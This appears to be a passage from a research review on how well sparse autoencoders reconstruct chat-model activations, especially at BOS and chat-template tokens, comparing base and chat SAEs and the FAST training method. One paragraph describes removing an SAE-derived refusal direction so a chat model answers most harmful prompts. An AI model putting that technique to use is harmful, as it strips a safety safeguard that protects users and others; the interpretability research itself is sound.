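The closest measurement is in *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a research note by chanind-goodfire from the interpretability company Goodfire, mainly about training SAEs with low-precision arithmetic. The SAEs were trained on ordinary text, leaving out the first position and all special tokens, then tested on the omitted positions. Vectors at the start of a sequence were 13.72 times as long as ordinary ones in Gemma 2 2B and 54.84 times as long in Qwen2.5 3B. With full-precision training, the error on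 rare, long vectors was 2.77 times the error on ordinary tokens for a dictionary of 32,768 latents, and 17.34 times for one of 131,072.

Those ratios are not ratios of FVU, because at equal proportional accuracy a vector 13.72 times as long has 188 times the squared error. The trend is more informative. Enlarging the dictionary made the SAE relatively worse on the vectors missing from its training.

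The note also partly separates the effect of vector length from that of absence from the training data. Low-precision training multiplied the error on long unfamiliar vectors, in one case by 27, but made little difference on an omitted class whose vectors were shorter than usual. Length, rather than unfamiliarity, made the SAE sensitive to the training method. The comparison does not show how large the error on short unfamiliar vectors was under either method, so absence from the training data could still matter at turn markers of ordinary length. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) reports that SAEs trained on one model of a base and chat pair failed on unusually long vectors from the other, and that these failures caused further errors downstream.

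Including long vectors in training creates the opposite problem. If the proportional error were the same at every position, one BOS token among 600 tokens would account for about 24 per cent of the squared loss in Gemma 2 2B and 83 per cent in Qwen2.5 3B. Rescaling every vector to the same length, as Gao and colleagues do, avoids this. Their SAEs for GPT-2 small reconstructed the first position unusually well by normalised error, although the original vectors there were more than ten times as long as those at other positions.

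Yet splicing harmed the model's predictions more at that position than elsewhere. A small proportional error in a long vector is still large in absolute terms. If an ordinary vector has length 1 and the first has length 10, missing 1 per cent of the first vector's squared length leaves an error of length 1, as long as an ordinary vector. Gao and colleagues suggest that the large component is used mainly by attention at later tokens, so errors in it affect those tokens too. A dominant component can also inflate an average score. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs that explained 99.96 per cent of the variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the main direction.

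### Density: too much for the allowed latents

The last template tokens before a reply may also carry more information than the SAE can express at once. Their activations can reflect the topic, the requested length and whether the request is harmful. Suppose such an activation is the sum of 100 orthogonal parts of equal strength, and a TopK SAE with $k=64$ has a perfect latent for each. The SAE can use only 64 of those latents, so it misses 36 per cent of the activation's squared length. It could fully reconstruct the activation of an ordinary word with 60 such parts. In real activations the parts differ in strength and the SAE drops the weakest, so the loss would be smaller, but a dropped part could still be the one a safety researcher is looking for.

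Gao and colleagues found that, on plain text, the normalised error rises with a token's position in the sequence, and they suspect that later activations contain more features. They used 64-token contexts, but the template tokens before a reply often come hundreds of tokens into a conversation. They also call the fixed number of latents per token "likely suboptimal". JumpReLU allows the number to vary, but its thresholds are learned from web text.

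A TopK SAE can use only a fixed number of latents per token, and some of these are latents that are active much of the time. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied latents in Gemma Scope that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Some track the distance from BOS or from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others follow the current subject of the text. When the directions these latents cover were removed from the activations, a new SAE trained on the result developed far fewer such latents, which is evidence that they are not just an accident of training. Each one that fires at a template token leaves a TopK SAE with one fewer latent for information about the request.

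However, template tokens might need fewer latents than words do, because a turn marker has no grammar or word meaning to represent. The opening tokens of a template need very few because their activations do not vary. Massive activations also limit the information a token can pass to the next layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that normalisation turns the vectors of different tokens with massive activations into nearly the same vector, which erases most of what distinguished them. Activation size is therefore the more likely problem at BOS, and density is the more likely problem at the tokens just before the reply. Counting the active latents at each template position in a JumpReLU SAE would be a simple first test of the density explanation.

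### Change: directions that chat training adds

Even a perfect dictionary for the base model may lack something the chat model uses. Suppose all base activations lie along the horizontal axis, so that the SAE needs only one latent, with direction $(1,0)$. Chat training then adds a vertical part, which is $+2$ when the model is about to refuse and $-2$ when it is about to comply. For two prompts that are otherwise alike, the activations and reconstructions are

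$$x_{\text{refuse}}=(3,\,2),\quad x_{\text{comply}}=(3,\,-2),\quad \hat{x}=(3,\,0)\ \text{for both}.$$

The latent has strength 3 in both cases. The errors are $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$, so the whole difference between refusing and complying is in the error. The SAE still captures 9/13, or 69 per cent, of the squared length, which may look good in an average. Allowing more active latents would not help, because no direction in the dictionary has a vertical component. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions would give the later layers the same vector for both prompts.

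With 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions, an SAE for Gemma 2 2B could cover every direction if it used enough latents at once, but sparsity prevents that. If the dictionary's directions were random, the one closest to a new direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with it and capture less than 1 per cent of its squared length. Learned directions are not random, so some new directions will have closer matches. Part of the new information would then appear under the label of an old latent.

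The chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found at template tokens are evidence of such new directions. But a base-model SAE could have learned the same directions from other text where the base model uses them. Minder and colleagues did not test such an SAE on these latents, so it remains an inference that it would miss these directions.

Results from Kissane and colleagues suggest that the residual streams of base and chat models are often very similar, excluding unusually long vectors. This is a reason to expect modest losses overall, but the streams could still differ greatly at a few template tokens.

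## Do SAEs trained on a base model carry over to its chat version?

Researchers usually say that SAEs trained on a base model carry over to its chat version. On the description page *gemma-scope-9b-it-res*, Google calls the few Gemma Scope SAEs trained on a chat model only "marginally better" than the base-model ones, which it expects to suffice in many cases. This view goes back to a July 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, who compared the two kinds of SAE in three model families. Later studies have mostly supported it, but nearly all of the evidence concerns ordinary words.

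### Three pairs of models

Kissane and colleagues used the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B. For each pair they trained one SAE on the base model's activations and one on the chat model's, at the same middle layer of the residual stream (layer 16 in Mistral). Both SAEs learned from the Pile, a public collection of text for pretraining language models. The researchers then spliced each SAE into each model and scored it on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, again from the Pile and without a chat template. The results for Mistral were:

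| SAE trained on | Spliced into | L0 | Rise in cross-entropy loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | base model | 95 | 0.12 | 68.1% |
| chat model | base model | 72 | 0.28 | 52.6% |
| chat model | chat model | 101 | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| base model | chat model | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |

The common view is based on the last two rows. In the chat model, the base SAE raises the loss by 0.10, and an SAE trained for that model raises it by 0.08. Using the base SAE harms reconstruction more than loss. It leaves 39.1 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 30.8 per cent for the chat SAE, even though the base SAE uses 25 more latents per token.

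In Qwen's chat model, the base SAE raised the loss less than the chat SAE did (0.24 against 0.43), but it also explained less of the variance (59.2 per cent against 76.1 per cent). A possible reason is that chat training makes a model worse at predicting web text. Without any SAE, Qwen's chat model had a loss of 2.99 on the Pile, compared with 2.29 for its base model. A reconstruction that drops some of what chat training added could push the chat model back towards its base version and so improve its predictions of web text. Kissane and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, a small rise in loss on web text is weak evidence that an SAE has kept the information specific to chat.

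### The vectors left out

Before computing these scores, Kissane and colleagues removed every activation above a certain length. The cut-off was about three times the average length in Mistral, and it was lower in Qwen and higher in Gemma. They did this because an SAE trained on one model of a pair could not reconstruct the longest vectors of the other. They also recorded which tokens these vectors came from:

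| Model | Share of tokens removed | Where the long vectors occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, base | 0.05% | all at BOS |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat | 0.17% | 29% at BOS, 71% elsewhere in the first ten positions |
| Gemma 2B, base | 0.19% | all at BOS |
| Gemma 2B, chat | 0.19% | all at BOS |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.19% | 63% at BOS, 26% at the first newline, 11% at paragraph symbols |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 0.22% | 53% at BOS, 46% at newlines |

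Qwen has no BOS token of its own, so the one in the table is presumably a token that the researchers' software placed at the start. By the table's figures, Mistral's chat model has slightly less than one newline with a long vector for every BOS token. This fits the pattern of massive activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues found in Llama 2. The sample had no chat-formatted conversations, so the table can't show whether turn markers have long vectors too.

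Excluding the 0.2 per cent of tokens with long activation vectors greatly changes some scores. When Kissane and colleagues kept these tokens, the mean squared error of the base SAE in Mistral's chat model rose from 1,327 to 724,350, and the loss increase went from 0.10 to 0.14. In Qwen's chat model, the loss increase went from 0.24 to 0.70, and the variance explained fell to −160 per cent, far worse than always guessing the average activation. Kissane and colleagues describe these as cascading errors, since a bad reconstruction at one token also disturbs the model's later computation.

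The average number of active latents in Mistral also rose, from 126 to 170. If the long vectors account for all of that rise, the base SAE activates about 20,000 of its roughly 131,000 latents at each one. The same calculation for Qwen gives about 16,600 latents, or half of its SAE's dictionary. These SAEs use ReLU, so nothing limits how many latents a long vector can activate. A researcher who looked up the active latents at such a token would find thousands of labels, most of them presumably false positives.

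### A cheap repair

The failure on long vectors turned out to be easy to fix. Kissane and colleagues continued training the Mistral base SAE on 5 million activations from the chat model, compared with 800 million for the chat SAE that they had trained from scratch. This time they removed nothing before scoring the SAEs:

| SAE in Mistral's chat model | L0 | Rise in loss | Variance explained | Mean squared error |
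|---|---|---|---|---|
| base SAE | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% | 724,350 |
| base SAE after extra training | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% | 1,189 |
| chat SAE trained from scratch | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% | 1,054 |

At the rate in the earlier table, 5 million tokens contain about 11,000 long vectors, which was evidently enough, probably because these vectors vary little from one text to another. Qwen's base SAE needed only 2.5 million activations for a similar improvement.

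The extra training again used text from the Pile, so the repair covers BOS tokens and newlines in web text, and the SAE was still not trained on any chat templates. Kissane and colleagues name chat-formatted data as a natural next step. They did not check how interpretable the latents were after the extra training, so it is unknown whether labels written for the original SAE still apply. Their result gives some reason to think that training on chat-formatted data would help, at least for template tokens whose activations hardly vary.

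### Fifty instructions

Kissane and colleagues ran one small test on chat data. They took about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a collection of requests for training chat models, and had Mistral's chat model answer them by always choosing the most probable next token. They then spliced in the SAEs at only the reply tokens or only the user's prompt tokens, and again removed the longest vectors.

On the replies, the base SAE raised the loss by 0.33 and the chat SAE by 0.30, more than three times the increase each caused on the Pile. They explained 49.7 and 54.4 per cent of the variance, respectively. The model's loss without an SAE was only 0.16, because the replies were its own high-probability outputs, so either SAE roughly tripled the loss. Both SAEs still scored more than 97 per cent on loss recovered.

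The base SAE again came close to the chat SAE, and Kissane and colleagues count this as further evidence of transfer. But both SAEs were trained on the Pile, and both did worse on chat text. Comparing them can show how much chat training changed the model, but not how much an SAE loses by not being trained on conversations, because that loss affects both alike. Two such SAEs could fail equally badly at a turn marker, and the result would still count as successful transfer.

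The results were stranger on the user's prompts, where splicing in the base SAE left the loss unchanged and splicing in the chat SAE reduced it by 0.08. As Kissane and colleagues acknowledge, the loss on these prompts is hard to interpret because chat models do not learn to predict what users write. The variance explained is more useful, at 52.3 per cent for the base SAE and 62.6 per cent for the chat SAE.

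### When transfer fails

The post's title says "usually" because the base SAE failed to transfer to the chat version of the first Gemma 2B. There, it raised the loss on the Pile by 6.99, compared with 0.06 for the chat SAE, and its reconstructions were much worse than guessing the average. The test excluded the long BOS vectors, so they did not cause the failure. Kissane and colleagues attribute it to an unusually large difference between the weights of the two models, which Tom Lieberum of Google DeepMind had noticed. Anyone who wants to reuse a base SAE therefore has to check the particular pair of models first.

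An independent project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, found the same split with models tuned for other purposes. An SAE for the base Mistral-7B worked almost as well in a version tuned on mathematics problems. It raised the loss by 0.16, compared with 0.15 in the base model, and explained 0.58 of the variance, compared with 0.68. An SAE for the first Gemma 2B failed in a version tuned on Python code, raising the loss by 4.21 instead of 0.51. That version came from Gemma's chat model, so it was two steps away from the base model. The project also shares two limitations with the original experiment, because it used the SAEs' own training text and removed long vectors.

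It did suggest that the outcome might be predicted from the average cosine similarity between the original and tuned models' activations, which was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. However, two pairs are too few to establish a rule, and high similarity between activations doesn't guarantee similar SAE latents. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) examined models after four kinds of further training, including tool use and safety. Their activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.960 with the original ones, but the similarity of the SAE latents computed from them fell as low as 0.557. A small change in an activation can push some latents across their thresholds, which changes the set of active latents.

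SAEs transfer better in Gemma 2 than in the earlier Gemma models, where transfer failed. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) spliced a Gemma Scope SAE into both versions of Gemma 2 2B and measured the loss on 409,000 tokens of web text. The loss rose by 0.863 in the base model and by 0.886 in the chat model, from which they conclude that the SAE transfers. It does in the sense that it harms both models about equally, but the harm is large. A rise of that size means that the probability of the correct next token typically falls to less than half of what it was.

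### Gemma Scope's chat SAEs

Lieberum and colleagues made a more thorough comparison with Gemma 2 9B. Besides the base-model SAEs, they trained SAEs on the chat model at layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 131,000 latents. They used the same training text as for the base model. But they put the template's user prefix before each document and the prefix for the model's reply after it, so the chat model processed each web document as if a user had sent it.

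Unlike the SAEs of Kissane and colleagues, these SAEs learned from some template tokens. If a document has about 1,000 tokens, a training run of 4 billion tokens contains about 4 million examples of the word "model" in its template position. But in these examples the word followed a web document, which seldom contains a request, and no reply came after it. Requests that a chat model would refuse must have been rare.

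Lieberum and colleagues left the user prefix out of the training data because its tokens' activations have much larger norms than those of other tokens and are the same for every document. Both are sensible reasons not to use dictionary capacity on it. In a conversation with several turns, however, later user prefixes follow other messages, so their activations can vary with what was said. The chat SAEs were not trained on these later prefixes either.

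The chat model wrote 1,024 replies to prompts sampled from the data Google used to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra. On these replies, the base SAEs raised the loss almost as little as the chat SAEs did, but the gap in FVU was clearly larger. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses features it already had, and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. An SAE that misses the new features would then explain less of the variance without raising the loss much. Even if this is right, a feature with little effect on the average token can matter a great deal at a few tokens, such as those where a refusal begins.

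Lieberum and colleagues also measured the FVU over the user's prompt together with the model prefix. This score includes template tokens from real conversations, but only as part of an average. On the same prompts, splicing in the base SAE sometimes reduced the loss, which they attribute to chat models not learning to predict users' messages. Rescaling the chat model's activations to the average length of the base model's did not help, so a general difference in length does not explain the gap between the two kinds of SAE.

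### Is it the model or the text?

An SAE trained on a base model can score worse on chats because the model has changed or because the text has. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Feature Drift*. They trained TopK SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each, using 2 billion tokens of web text per SAE. Running the base models on real user conversations instead of web text raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5 per cent. Switching to the chat models on the same conversations added another 2 to 3 per cent, so most of the increase came from the change of text.

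Galichin and colleagues trained their chat SAEs on conversations, so the comparison reflects differences in both the training text and the model. The base SAEs did about 9 per cent worse than the chat SAEs. The gap might have been wider if the chat SAEs had not had only a quarter as much training data. In the Qwen2.5 models, the base SAEs lost hardly anything in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which also fits the idea that the text matters more than the model. They left out BOS and end-of-sequence tokens and did not report the error by type of token.

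Galichin and colleagues then looked at web tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, depending on depth. The base SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation had a squared error between 0.3 and 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. The reconstruction was therefore closer to the chat activation than the base activation was, but this is a weak test because the tokens were selected for having activations that lie far apart. The sets of latents active in the two models overlapped by only 10 to 50 per cent. They call this feature drift, meaning that chat training leaves the old directions useful but changes when they are active.

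One of their experiments does concern a template token. They computed a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B at the last token before the reply, by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They then chose the 64 latents of a base-model SAE that responded most strongly to harmful prompts in the chat model, and combined their directions to match the refusal direction as closely as possible. The combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, which corresponds to about 26 per cent of the refusal direction's squared length.

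The combined direction only partly matched the refusal direction, but removing it from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 100 per cent to about 10, as low as with the full refusal direction. Adding it to harmless prompts caused refusals about half the time. The base model's SAE therefore contains latents that respond to harmful requests at this template token and whose directions can control refusal, which is better than one would expect from the argument about missing directions. However, the researchers picked the latents using their knowledge of which prompts were harmful. They did not measure how much of the activation the SAE reconstructs at that token, and the best combination of 64 latents left out about three quarters of the refusal direction.

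Depth may matter too. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared base and chat SAEs at six layers of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. At five of the layers the two were nearly interchangeable, even when the model was answering instructions. At the deepest, layer 27, the base SAE raised the loss on those answers far more than the chat SAE did. Kissane and colleagues tested only middle layers, and Galichin and colleagues went about three quarters of the way up, so ordinary chat models could have a similar problem near the output that neither study would have detected.

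### What the tests leave open at template tokens

Transfer has a reasonably clear meaning for ordinary words. At middle layers in most pairs of models, a base SAE harms the chat model's predictions about as much as a chat SAE does, and it explains somewhat less of the variance. The absolute amount of harm varies widely across SAEs.

The evidence for template tokens varies by position. At BOS, base SAEs failed in the Mistral and Qwen chat models until they had some extra training. The opening user prefix is missing even from the training data of Gemma Scope's chat SAEs, and none of these studies reports a score for later user prefixes or end-of-turn markers. The model prefix is scored only together with the user's prompt, which could hide a complete failure on the prefix. Suppose a 200-token prompt has an FVU of 0.20 and the five template tokens after it have an FVU of 1. If all tokens vary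 equally, the combined FVU is 0.22. Li and colleagues avoided this by measuring the error on special tokens separately.

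## How large is the error on special tokens, and how much does chat training reduce it?

Training an SAE on chats, one conversation at a time, greatly reduces its squared error on special tokens. In the most prominent example, the error is 23 times smaller than after training on web text. Li and colleagues found this by training 240 SAEs on seven chat models and scoring special tokens separately. The effect on the models' predictions is less consistent. In one model, the SAE with the smallest error at special tokens disturbed the predictions there the most.

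### Three training regimes

Li and colleagues compared three ways of preparing the training text:

| Regime | Text | How the chat model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Block training on web text | the Pile | documents joined and cut into blocks of 2,048 tokens |
| Block training on chats | five public chat collections | conversations joined and cut in the same way |
| FAST | the same chats, in the model's template | each conversation alone, up to 8,192 tokens |

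FAST stands for Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training. The two kinds of block training differ only in their training text, so comparing them shows the effect of chat data. Comparing FAST with block training on chats shows the effect of processing each conversation separately.

The models are the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, and Qwen2.5 7B, 3B, 1.5B and 0.5B. Li and colleagues trained both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on three to five layers of each model's residual stream. The SAEs have 8 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and the smaller models also have SAEs with 16 times as many. Each SAE was trained on 41 million tokens, about a hundredth of what even the shortest Gemma Scope runs used. The test set is 5,000 held-out dialogues from the chat collections, so the SAEs trained on web text are tested on an unfamiliar kind of text, as happens when researchers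 apply them to chat models.

The study's only list of special tokens, in the section on steering, contains the turn and header markers and the ordinary words "user" and "assistant". The study's first version, *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025), includes these two words because they often appear next to the markers. The list omits BOS, "system" and newlines. The error figures probably use the same list, though this isn't stated. If so, they cover "user" and "assistant" but not the newline after "assistant", which is the position from which Qwen predicts the first word of a reply.

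### The headline number is a logarithm

For $N$ conversations, where conversation $i$ has $L_i$ tokens and each activation has $n$ numbers, the error is

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{j=1}^{L_i}\frac{\lVert x_{ij}-\hat{x}_{ij}\rVert_2^2}{n}.$$

Every conversation counts equally, so a token in a short conversation weighs more than one in a long one. Li and colleagues report the base-2 logarithm of the resulting error. A difference of 1 between two scores means one error is twice the other, and a negative score means the error is below 1.

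The abstract of the first version gives FAST a "mean squared error of 0.6468", against 5.1985 and 1.5096 for the two kinds of block training (the full results have 1.5093). The abstract that Li and colleagues published at the ICML conference in 2026 calls the number "log-scaled". Neither abstract mentions that it covers only special tokens. It belongs to a ReLU SAE on layer 18 of Qwen2.5 7B, whose errors look like this without the logarithm:

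| Training regime | ReLU, special tokens | ReLU, all tokens | JumpReLU, special tokens | JumpReLU, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block training on web text | 36.7 | 4.0 | 0.0625 | 0.0104 |
| Block training on chats | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.0037 | 0.0087 |
| FAST | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.0012 | 0.0017 |

With the ReLU SAE, chat data reduces the special-token error 13-fold, and separate processing reduces it by a further factor of 1.8, for a total reduction of about 23-fold. Reading the logarithms as plain errors would make this look like an eightfold reduction. The error across all tokens falls by only about a third.

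### A few tokens can supply nearly all the error

The next table divides the special-token figure by the all-token figure for layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B. A value of 1 would mean special tokens are no worse than average.

| Training regime | Error, JumpReLU | Error, ReLU | KL divergence, JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block training on web text | 45 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Block training on chats | 20 | 1.0 | 12 |
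| FAST | 5.3 | 0.7 | 22 |

The JumpReLU SAE trained on web text has an error at special tokens that is 45 times its average. If those tokens make up 2 per cent of the text, they account for about 90 per cent of the squared error. The ratio is much lower for the ReLU SAE because it reconstructs ordinary tokens far less accurately. When trained with FAST, the ReLU SAE has a below-average error at special tokens.

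The smallest Qwen models are more extreme. On layers 4 and 14 of the 1.5B model and layers 4 and 12 of the 0.5B model, all sixteen JumpReLU SAEs from block training have a ratio of 93 or 94, even though their special-token errors range from 0.03 to about 3. One would expect a ratio this steady if the same few tokens supplied practically all of the squared error in both averages. In that case, the all-token scores of these SAEs would barely reflect their error on ordinary words. Under FAST, the ratio is never much above 3.

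The activations of individual latents suggest why. Li and colleagues averaged each latent's highest activation at a given token over 1,000 samples. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, under every SAE training regime, one latent averages between 235 and 580 at both the marker that opens a turn and the word "user". No other latent averages above 3 at either token. The SAE's directions have length one, so a latent with an activation of 300 adds a vector of length 300 to the reconstruction. This is indirect evidence that massive activations occur at a turn marker and even at a role token. In Qwen2.5 3B, such a latent appears at the marker but not at "user".

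The size of the error is hard to judge because Li and colleagues do not divide it by the length or variance of the activations. The smaller JumpReLU SAE trained on web text for layer 14 of the 1.5B model has a special-token error of 2.1 per dimension. That is small for an activation vector of length 300, whose squared entries average about 59 in this model, but it could exceed the average squared entry at an ordinary marker.

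### Smaller errors, but not always better predictions

Li and colleagues also spliced the JumpReLU SAEs into the models and measured the KL divergence. On layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, FAST reduced the overall divergence 38-fold compared with training on web text, from 0.000995 to 0.000026. At special tokens it reduced the divergence only 5-fold, from 0.0029 to 0.00057. The ratio of special-token to overall divergence, shown in the last column of the table, therefore rose from 2.9 to 22 even though both divergences fell. In all twelve settings they tested, the divergence under FAST was 1.2 to 22 times as high at special tokens as on average.

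The table below shows the effect of chat data and the effect of processing each conversation separately. Each entry is the factor by which the change reduced the error on special tokens, for JumpReLU SAEs with the smaller dictionary. A value below 1 means the error increased.

| Model and layer | Error: chat data | Error: separate processing | KL: chat data | KL: separate processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
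| Qwen2.5 0.5B, layer 12 | 1.8 | 3.6 million | 1.1 | 1,600 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, layer 14 | 1.7 | 4,400 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, layer 18 | 0.95 | 330 | 1.6 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 20 | 7.0 | 37 | 12 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 9 | 9.7 | 11 | 39 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 12 | 1.5 | 20 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 20 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

In every row, separate processing reduces the error more than chat data does, so the headline example, where chat data accounted for most of the reduction, is not typical. In the three smaller Qwen models, adding the markers to the training text barely reduced the error when the SAE was trained on blocks.

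A large drop in error can have little effect on predictions. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, separate processing cut the special-token error by a factor of 4,400 but the divergence in next-token predictions by a factor of only 1.4. In Qwen2.5 7B, FAST had by far the smallest error, yet its divergence at special tokens was 0.0015, compared with 0.00003 for block training on chats. FAST also had the highest overall divergence of the three regimes in that model. Li and colleagues note that FAST has the lowest overall divergence in 11 of the 12 settings but do not explain the exception.

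The divergence at special tokens is also a limited test of whether an SAE preserves what matters for a conversation, because the token after a marker or role word is often part of the template. In Qwen's format, for instance, a newline always follows "assistant", so an SAE could lose all information about the coming reply at that token without changing the prediction there. The effect would appear only at later tokens, which the special-token score leaves out.

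The change in cross-entropy loss is measured over all tokens. With FAST, it stays between −0.51 and +0.37 per cent in all twelve settings. For Qwen2.5 3B, block training on chats raised the loss by about 40 per cent, and training on web text raised it by 46 or 51 per cent, depending on the dictionary. At least in this model, the errors under block training made predictions much worse.

### Does unrelated text contaminate the training?

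Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of FAST to what they call attention contamination. In a block, the tokens of one conversation can attend to the unrelated text before it, which alters their activations and, through them, the gradient that trains the SAE. They write the gradient from a block as a clean gradient plus a disturbance:

$$g_{\text{block}}=g_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon.$$

They then compare the squared length of the average gradient with its variance, a quantity called the gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR). If $\varepsilon$ averages out to zero and is uncorrelated with the clean gradient, the variances simply add up:

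$$\text{GSNR}_{\text{block}}\approx\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{clean}}+\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}<\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{clean}}}=\text{GSNR}_{\text{clean}}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average clean gradient. A standard bound for plain gradient descent suggests that block training needs about $1+\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}/\sigma^2_{\text{clean}}$ times as many steps to make the same progress. The SAEs were trained with Adam, so the bound is only a rough guide.

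Over the first 100 steps on Llama 3.1 8B, the GSNR was higher with FAST (0.36 to 0.50) than with either kind of block training (0.21 to 0.26), as predicted. If the average gradient is the same, FAST roughly halves the variance, and block training would need about twice as many steps. A twofold difference in efficiency seems unlikely to explain why block training leaves errors hundreds or thousands of times larger in the smaller Qwen models. The first 100 steps also cover only 12,800 of the 41 million training tokens.

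This whole argument depends on the disturbance averaging out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if it does not, contamination could bias the gradient as well as make it noisier. More training would not remove that bias, because the SAE would be learning to reconstruct activations somewhat different from those in the test.

One of two further experiments tested whether FAST benefits from its longer limit of 8,192 tokens. This was unlikely, since 96.6 per cent of the conversations fit into 2,048 tokens. On layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, FAST with a limit of 2,048 tokens still had a special-token error 5.9 times smaller than that of block training on chats, compared with 6.5 times smaller for normal FAST. The KL divergence also barely changed. Context length therefore explains very little of the gain, at least in this model.

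In the other experiment, Li and colleagues put 512 tokens of unrelated text before every conversation and otherwise left FAST unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, the GSNR fell to between 0.20 and 0.28, about the same as with block training. In Qwen2.5 7B, it fell from 0.50 to 0.22 at step 10 but only from 0.31 to 0.30 at step 50. This is good evidence that a prefix makes early gradients noisier. But they do not report the reconstruction error of an SAE trained this way, so the experiment does not show that contamination causes the larger errors.

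A simpler explanation may account for much of the gain in Qwen. Without a BOS token, a conversation processed on its own begins with a turn marker in the first position, where massive activations are most common. FAST repeatedly trains the SAE on the same activation vector from this position, and the test dialogues contain it too. In block training, the first position usually holds some other token and nearly every turn marker has text before it, so the SAE may rarely be trained on the high-norm vector that dominates its test score.

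This would explain why chat data alone barely helped the smaller Qwen models, and why separate processing helped less in Llama, whose conversations start with BOS. It would also fit the prefix experiment, because 512 extra tokens move the marker out of the first position. It remains a guess, since the study does not separate the first marker from later ones and the training software may add its own token at the start. Scoring the first marker separately would test it. Another test would be to train on blocks that always begin with a new conversation. If position is the cause, most of the gain should remain, even though later conversations in the block can still attend to earlier ones.

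### Where FAST loses, and whether the comparison is fair

FAST has the lowest special-token error in 77 of 80 comparisons. The three exceptions are ReLU SAEs on layer 4 of the 1B and 8B Llama models, where block training on chats is better by at most 6 per cent. On all tokens, another method has lower error than FAST in 15 of the 80 comparisons, seven of them in Qwen2.5 3B. Most of these differences are small, but on layer 4 of Llama 3.2 3B, one JumpReLU SAE trained with FAST has 25 times the error of its counterpart trained on web text. FAST can therefore reduce error on special tokens while increasing it on ordinary ones, which matters if the SAE is meant for general use.

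Some of the differences look erratic. On layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, changing from web text to chats reduces the all-token error of the smaller ReLU SAE by 7 per cent and that of the JumpReLU SAE by a factor of 277. The text is the same for both SAEs, so something about the JumpReLU training must cause the gap. The settings list a single random seed, and there is no estimate of run-to-run variation. The consistent direction of the special-token results is therefore more trustworthy than the size of any one gain.

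A more serious problem is sparsity. Li and colleagues gave all three regimes the same penalty weight (0.01 per active latent for JumpReLU SAEs and 5 on the L1 penalty for ReLU SAEs), but this does not guarantee the same number of active latents. With JumpReLU, activating an extra latent lowers the loss whenever it reduces the squared error by more than 0.01, and how often that happens depends on the activations and on what the SAE has learned. They do not report L0, the average number of active latents per token, so part of FAST's advantage could come from using more latents.

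The JumpReLU SAEs seem to activate a great many latents per token. On layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, the FAST JumpReLU SAE has an all-token error about 17,000 times smaller than the FAST ReLU SAE. Splicing in a FAST SAE changes the loss by about half a per cent at most, while the Gemma Scope SAE that Farrell and colleagues tested did much more harm despite far longer training. The FAST SAEs had so little training that they are unlikely to be both this accurate and as sparse as Gemma Scope's. If they activate thousands of latents per token, their low errors are weak evidence about the sparse SAEs that researchers use to interpret models. Comparing the three regimes at equal L0 would resolve this.

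### Interpretability scores

To test whether FAST also gives clearer latents, Li and colleagues picked 128 active latents at random from each of 36 JumpReLU SAEs. For each latent, GPT-4o scored the consistency of the five sentences with the highest activations, from 1 for no discernible pattern to 5 for a clear pattern without exceptions. FAST scored best throughout. In the smaller SAE for Llama 3.2 3B, 21.1 per cent of FAST's latents got a 4 or 5, compared with 10.2 per cent for block training on chats and 7.0 per cent for block training on web text.

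Even with FAST, nearly four in five latents in that SAE scored 3 or less. The five strongest examples also show a latent at its most consistent and omit its weaker activations, a limitation that Li and colleagues mention. They drew the latents at random from the whole dictionary, so we can't tell from the scores whether the latents active at special tokens are any clearer.

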